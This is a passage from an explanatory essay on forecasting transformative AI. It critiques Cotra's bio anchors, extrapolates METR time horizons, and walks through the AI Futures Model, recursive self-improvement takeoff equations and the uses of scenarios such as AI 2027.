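Threefold progress a year halves the computation needed every 7.6 months. The studies Cotra cited gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, so even a distribution covering that whole range would have missed the true value. If she had gone beyond the evidence and put 10% on threefold progress and 90% on her original figure, the chance of arrival by 2031 in the simplified model would have risen from 5% to 8.5%, and the median would have moved about a year earlier. With 25% on threefold progress, the chance would have risen to about 13.5%. A wider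 distribution would have improved the forecast for the early years a little, but she needed better evidence to get the median right.

In its 2022 walk-through, Astral Codex Ten tried a halving time of 1.5 years for algorithms, but combined it with slower price declines, smaller budgets and different weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the forecast look robust. Varying the halving time alone would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

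Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Because the model can give either 2030 or 2050, forecasters may be choosing inputs to suit a date they already find reasonable. One commenter on the retrospective raised this concern about Cotra. Astral Codex Ten replied that the AlexNet study was almost the only evidence she had, and that rounding its rate the other way would still have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision changed several other assumptions, so she had more freedom to choose her inputs than the reply suggested.

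### Was it only one input?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) blames the method instead. Rough estimates work when each part is off by a factor of about two, because errors in different directions partly cancel. With five such parts, the total error is typically less than a factor of five. But this doesn't help if the process that produces the parts isn't grounded in reality. The paper argues that the nematodes were a sign of this problem, and that averaging several anchors hides it.

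The evolution anchor doesn't explain why the median was late, though. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The extreme anchors distorted the tails more than the median, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors together held a quarter of the weight.

A more serious problem concerns the starting point. Cotra judged how far AI falls short of the brain partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays commenter David Schneider-Joseph's observation that these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide little information about the AI methods of 2020.

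Shifting the reference date by twenty years changes the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, and by 9.5 if algorithms improve threefold a year. The corrected model's forecast of 2030 therefore depends on a reference date that nobody has measured.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The retrospective gives no error range for the threefold rate, and the true uncertainty is probably large. If computing power keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow by 12 orders of magnitude in 14 years with twofold annual algorithmic progress, and in a little over ten years with fourfold progress.

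Researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing models of different sizes and dates, but the sample of models can bias the estimate. If the best-funded developers also have the best algorithms, researchers may attribute some of the algorithms' benefit to computing power and underestimate the rate. If developers with less computing power compensate with better algorithms, the estimate will be too high.

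Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer while they answer, which makes it harder to say what the estimate should include. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training, so it has no separate input for this kind of progress. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of the recent speed-up to it, since GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. According to Astral Codex Ten, the change is too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

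## Extrapolating measured capability

Forecasts based on computing power depend on an estimate of how much transformative AI would need, which nobody can check in advance. A forecaster can instead measure what AI systems already do, plot the results against time and extend the line. Most tests are little use for this, because AI systems soon get nearly everything right and the harder test that follows has a different scale. The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem. METR rates every task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts a two-second task and an eight-hour task on one scale.

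### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

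METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The system's 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

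Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. A slope of about 0.6 roughly fits METR's figures for it. With that slope, the curve gives it an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance for a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, which means it fails about one in five tasks that take a person that long.

METR (2026) defines the horizon as the amount of human labour an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. People often take it to be how long the system can work alone, but the system usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start each task without background knowledge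 of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire rather than by someone who knows the project.

### Reading a date off the trend

If the horizon doubles every D days, the wait until it grows from h to a target H is:

wait = D × log₂(H/h)

A work-month is about 167 hours, so going from a 12-hour horizon to a month-long one takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings. With a doubling time of 89 days, that takes 338 days, so a system released around January 2027 would have a month-long horizon. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, it takes 786 days, which moves the date to spring 2028.

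METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The correction changes the doubling time much less, because it lowers the latest horizon by at most 20%, or about a third of one doubling, and there have been about eight doublings since the start of 2024.

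An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the slope. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is six hours instead of twelve, the wait grows by one doubling, or 89 days on the fast trend. The choice of reliability level matters much more. A work-month is 7.1 doublings away from the model's 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, or about 630 days at 89 days each. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR finds the two trends very similar.

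A month-long horizon would not by itself amount to AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and hard-to-specify goals. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

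### Whether the trend bends upward

With a constant doubling time, the horizon takes as long to go from one year to two as from one hour to two. Some forecasters expect later doublings to come faster. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for all of them, however many there are, is:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

The horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, which is 890 days, or less than two and a half years, if the first doubling takes 89 days. The change is modest over a few doublings. For example, the 3.8 doublings needed to reach a work-month take 294 days instead of 338. The next table starts from an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a first doubling of four months, and counts a work-year as 2,000 hours.

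| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 7.1 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1 work-year | 10.7 | 43 months | 27 months |
| 3 work-years | 12.3 | 49 months | 29 months |
| 130 work-years | 17.7 | 71 months | 34 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 40 months |

On the bending curve, the horizon the target requires hardly affects the date, since raising it from one work-year to 130 adds only seven months. The date depends mainly on how fast the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40.

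In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, centred on this curve. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It started from 15 minutes, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and gave 45% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. That curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. According to titotal, a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the forecast still peaked in mid-2026.

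titotal had other complaints. The forecasters had entered the 10% as a fixed number, with no uncertainty, and had given weak reasons for it. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but if earlier models waited longer for release, the true pace of progress was slower than the release dates suggest. The model also gave absurd results for the past. Run backwards, it implied that early AI systems had made AI research slower than it would have been without them.

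The forecasters agreed that the last result came from a bug, and fixing it alone moved the median nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from a second critic, moved Lifland's model median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters called this normal for a young field and argued that a flawed model was still better than intuition alone, but the change was very large for someone deciding whether to act on a 2027 date.

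They kept the upward-bending curve. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible with a finite amount of computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They answered the objection about nanoseconds by saying that a doubling time applies to a particular level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

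That seems a fair answer to the nanosecond example. The argument from infinity is also persuasive if you accept that AI will eventually outperform people at everything, because METR defines the horizon by comparison with people. But the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and horizons of months, beyond anything METR has measured.

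The choice of curve can move the forecast by years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the old model with median inputs predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the bending curve and in September 2028 on a plain exponential. In the newer model, switching to a plain exponential moves Kokotajlo's Automated Coder date five years later, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months, the date is 2030.

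### What the past data can settle

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kinds of curve would have forecast progress best. Epoch AI fitted eight of them to the early part of each data series, checked their predictions against later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly judged them by their errors over the following six months. The four series were:

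- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- an index built from mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best forecasts on these came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

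A straight line on the logarithm of the horizon means exponential growth, so for METR's data this result favours a switch to a faster exponential over a doubling time that keeps shrinking. It doesn't rule out a shrinking doubling time, because several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. METR had earlier found that a plain exponential fitted the data for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

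If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it may not last. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the 2026 figures, argues that companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, and that horizon growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as the training takes up a large share. Kokotajlo held much the same view in December 2025. The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, because reinforcement learning is unusually well suited to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

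### The coding stage of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project turned METR's trend into a forecast of the Automated Coder in its December 2025 model. The forecaster supplies the current doubling time, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next and the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then works in three steps:

1. It converts the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, so that each doubling of the horizon requires a certain increase in effective compute.
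2. It extends that trend until the horizon reaches the required length, which gives the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
3. It simulates how quickly the leading company gets there, with slower growth in chips, money and staff pushing the date back and AI's help with research bringing it forward.

Steps 1 and 2 rest on the trend in METR's data, but the required horizon is a guess. In December, Kokotajlo put it at three years and Lifland at roughly 130. One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* thought both were far higher than necessary. A high figure can make sense if it allows for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work, which depends on knowledge that engineers pick up over years on a project. The table above shows why two forecasters who disagree this much about the requirement can still give fairly close dates if both expect the trend to bend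 upward.

The new model gave a later date than the old one mostly because the group had changed how it modelled progress. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments use added about another. Revised inputs, mostly for the horizon trend, added the remaining year.

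Both forecasters then manually moved the model's dates for the Automated Coder later. Kokotajlo chose 2030, and Lifland chose mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected the Automated Coder much sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The previous medians they gave are slightly earlier than the dates published in December.) METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and models released since then had stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he required from three years to one.

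The simplified bending curve shows roughly how much each change mattered. Cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait for a three-year horizon from 40 months to 29, and then lowering the required horizon to one year takes off only two more months. On a plain exponential, the same changes shorten the wait by 18 months and 6 months. On both curves, most of the reduction comes from the doubling time, which is the better measured of the two inputs.

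### Where METR's tasks run out

The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. In METR's suite of 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

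There are so few difficult tasks that a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. If METR excludes the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from its high scores on one small set of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks.

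The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks with the longest estimates are therefore probably shorter than estimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

The shape of the fitted curve also means that a model's measured horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. When METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's actual failures on those tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

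METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that the intervals overlap even for models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. METR may still be able to tell such models apart, because both attempt largely the same tasks and an unrepresentative selection shifts both results in the same direction. The objection is stronger when a forecaster tries to detect a change in the trend over a few months.

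METR would need much longer tasks to tell whether the doublings are getting faster. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and first doubles in four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 96 hours after a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it reaches about 125 hours. These differ by a factor of only 1.3, less than METR's usual error, and both are far longer than any task in the suite. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six, but measuring that difference would require tasks that take people months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that the cost of building such tasks would make METR give up by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell a steady exponential from a horizon about to become infinite.

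### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and combined all three in a weighted mixture. Lifland and colleagues give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading company. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1.

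A simple version uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI currently makes the engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to specify than the time horizon it would need, but today's uplift is much harder to measure than today's horizon. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 moves the simple forecast to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

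The five-month doubling time is even less well supported. It draws on two surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, which would imply doubling every two months. But as the AI Futures Project notes, the first figure is a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months after allowing for an unusually strong model in the second survey and deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

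The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster extends that relation and guesses how much the company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same model of computing power and research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

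The August forecasts, the first to include their colleague Brendan Halstead, assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The table gives each forecaster's medians for the Automated Coder as first published, and the August 80% intervals.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
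| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are up to forty years apart. Much of that difference comes from how much each forecaster trusts the model. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, because events had been unfolding at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland again moved his median later to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

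## Forecasting the route: research feedback, takeoff speed and scenarios

An Automated Coder would write all of a company's code, but people would still choose what to build and which experiments to run. How fast AI improves after that depends on how much each better system helps to produce the next one. Takeoff models represent this as a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. If the loop is strong enough, years of progress could happen in months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

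Most of these models concentrate on software, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to reach a data centre. The extra workforce could be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that do expert-level research at about today's running costs. They estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. (The authors include Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

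### When the loop speeds itself up

More researchers speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A standard equation from the economics of growth includes both effects:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

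*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper. With those values, doubling A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40 = 2.64 through extra research effort and divides it by 2^1.01 = 2.01 because ideas become harder to find. Progress is then 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If λ were 0.70 instead, each doubling would take 24% longer than the last.

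The ratio r = λ/β determines which of these happens. While progress is steady, each doubling of research effort comes with a 2^r-fold improvement in efficiency. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the automated workforce, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings take about 17 months and make software 512 times as efficient, and the tenth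 takes 12 days.

The evidence for r > 1 is thin. One of the estimates has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both a loop that fades and one that accelerates very quickly. Physical limits must also push r below 1 eventually, and the equation leaves out several things that could slow the loop much earlier:

- **Computing power for experiments.** If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, it might. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled.
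- **Data.** An AI system can quickly test whether a change to its own code helps. Biology offers slower and costlier feedback, so progress there may lag behind.
- **Tasks that AI can't do.** Suppose research consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does its share instantly. Automating half of them doubles the speed of research, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The last few tasks therefore matter more than all the others.
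- **Waiting.** A large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are available.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Earlier arguments about takeoff speed, including a long one between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, were mostly qualitative. Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model made the loop explicit by dividing research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how the parts fit together:

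1. The effective compute available for training determines what share of the research tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the total research input.
3. A growth equation with diminishing returns converts the input into more efficient software.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, which automates more tasks.

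The forecaster has to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, about the rate in recent years. Without research feedback, AI crosses the gap in four years. If each order of magnitude gained doubles the pace of growth, AI crosses it in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 years, or a little under two.

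A small gap and a strong effect from partial automation each make takeoff faster. Neither is easy to estimate in advance, because the gap describes systems that nobody has built. Davidson's model also continues past full automation, but he didn't intend it to be accurate for that period.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the coding stage ends with the Automated Coder. After that, extra coding ability matters less and less because the company has more code than it has computing power to test. Further progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results, because a company with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

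The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. It goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has fairly good taste when it takes over coding, and if that taste improves quickly. The third stage runs from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, and ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

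In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better research taste is enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take less time than the last, without more computing power or coding ability. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

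With Lifland's median inputs it doesn't happen, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Most of this difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. The next table shows the ratio's effect if the first doubling takes four months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

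| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 11 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| The same | 20 months | 40 months | never finishes |
| 20% longer | 30 months | 104 months | never finishes |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The full model also adds computing power over time, so takeoff can be quick even when progress from taste alone would slow. It gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland's own figures, 30% and 60%, are higher because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because a company with plentiful AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

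Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence about takeoff over the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than particular input values. That is a good reason to keep a wide distribution over takeoff speeds.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Chan and colleagues' r describes research that AI does entirely by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration can be written as:

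r × s > 1

Here s is the percentage by which research effort rises when a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI more capable. In the simple model of full automation, s is 1. Today it should be lower, because better AI helps with only part of the research.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been growing about threefold a year. To estimate s, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so the loop sustains itself only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The strength of the loop, r × s, is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Over 15 points, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive, but it would have to become about eight times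 as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and a different value of r could reverse the result. With r = 1.2, the threshold is 13% per point, but with r = 1.9 it is 8%, which today's loop would already exceed. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and tenfold progress would also put r near 2.

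Other evidence could point to a weaker loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than 1 unless algorithmic progress has sped up too. The 9% also depends on self-reported productivity. METR's survey of technical workers gave a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the 4 times reported by Anthropic's staff.

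Chan and colleagues agree that AI's help with research hasn't reached the threshold. They expect newer systems to approach it, since automation should push s toward 1. The main disagreement is whether the acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues show how it could be only a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, and even making that process free would cut the total by only half. Progress then stalls until AI also improves the other process.

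They also distinguish faster AI research from faster growth in the wider economy. AI might become very good at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. A forecaster who expects research to accelerate therefore needs further evidence before moving her date for transformative AI forward to match.

Observers may not be able to tell from the pace of progress when the loop has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the loop to the reproduction number of an epidemic and points out that progress can be rapid below 1 and look ordinary just above it. At a strength of 0.6, a boost that would have raised efficiency by 1% on its own leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At a strength of 1.05, if β is about 1, each doubling takes about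 3% less time than the last, which would be very hard to notice at first.

### From a single date to a distribution

If r stays above 1, software efficiency in the growth equation becomes infinite after a time of 1/[(λ − β)g], where g is the current growth rate. A doubling time of 4.5 months makes g about 0.154 a month. With λ − β = 0.39, efficiency becomes infinite 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65, months after full automation. Chan and colleagues treat such a date as the point where the equation breaks down, because no real quantity becomes infinite.

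Li and colleagues show how misleading the precision is. They keep the same average initial rate of progress but have improvements arrive one at a time after random waits. Each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor and makes the next one likely to come sooner. Everything else in the table below is the same in every row.

| Effect of each improvement on efficiency | Average time to the explosion | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
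|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the short and long waits mostly cancel out and the distribution is narrow. If it consists of a few large ones, a long wait at the start can delay everything, and a short one can bring the explosion within a year. Whether the explosion happens still depends on whether r is above 1, not on this randomness.

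Li and colleagues warn that these numbers illustrate their mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody has measured the typical size of an idea, and the model leaves out limits on data and computing power.

Uncertainty about r can widen the distribution of waiting times much more than the random arrival of ideas does. Li and colleagues fit a distribution for r to the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 26% chance that r is at or below 1 and no explosion happens. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. When r is only slightly above 1, acceleration is certain in the model but extremely slow, and this possibility alone makes the average wait across values of r above 1 infinite.

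The timing of the explosion stays just as uncertain, relative to the time remaining, as it gets closer. When each idea doubles efficiency, the expected time remaining is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. So a government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while doublings take at least 5.6 months on average.

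It may not recognize the acceleration by then. An ideal observer who sees every idea arrive, and knows exactly what steady and accelerating progress would look like, needs nine such ideas to tell the two kinds of progress apart with a 5% error rate. That takes 17 months on average, which leaves less than two months. With 1% ideas, the same test takes under seven months and leaves about ten months.

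Any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it keeps efficiency finite, at least in the version of the model that Li and colleagues study. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency still doubles about every six months, which is extraordinarily fast. An infinite value in a takeoff model is therefore weak evidence about the real limit of AI, but removing it doesn't by itself make takeoff slow.

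### Scenarios and what they are for

A scenario follows a single route step by step and describes what people would do during a takeoff, which a distribution over takeoff lengths doesn't. *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its rivals as AI takes over AI research.

The forecasters divided the scenario's takeoff into steps from one milestone to the next. For each step, they estimated how long the existing human researchers would need by themselves, then how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people four years would take under five months if AI made research ten times as fast throughout. They let the speed-up grow during each step and simulated the whole sequence many times to get a distribution. The scenario is one path through that distribution, with companies and governments reacting along the way.

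Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily overlook how improbable the whole scenario is.

The steps in a good scenario usually aren't independent. Suppose the theory behind a ten-step scenario has an even chance of being right, and each step has a 95% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 65% chance if it is wrong. Each step then has an overall probability of 80%, but the chance of all ten happening is 31%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent. This is still well below one half, so even a forecaster with a very good theory should expect to get some of the scenario wrong.

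The probability of a scenario's full sequence of events also differs from the probability of its outcome. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, but a year or two later and without one company so far ahead. The scenario could be wrong about OpenBrain's large lead but right about automated research, so anyone grading a scenario has to score such claims separately.

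Writing a scenario can expose gaps that are not visible in a curve, because the author has to explain where the computing power comes from, who controls the AI systems and how a rival responds. Critics can then object to a particular step. Sarma and colleagues compare scenario writing with defence planning. Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because an invasion is plausible, would have grave consequences and requires advance preparation.

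Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI scenarios the same way, and asking how different policies would change the route. They also suggest deciding in advance which observations would require a review of the plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. A government can prepare for those events without accepting the rest of the scenario.

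## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

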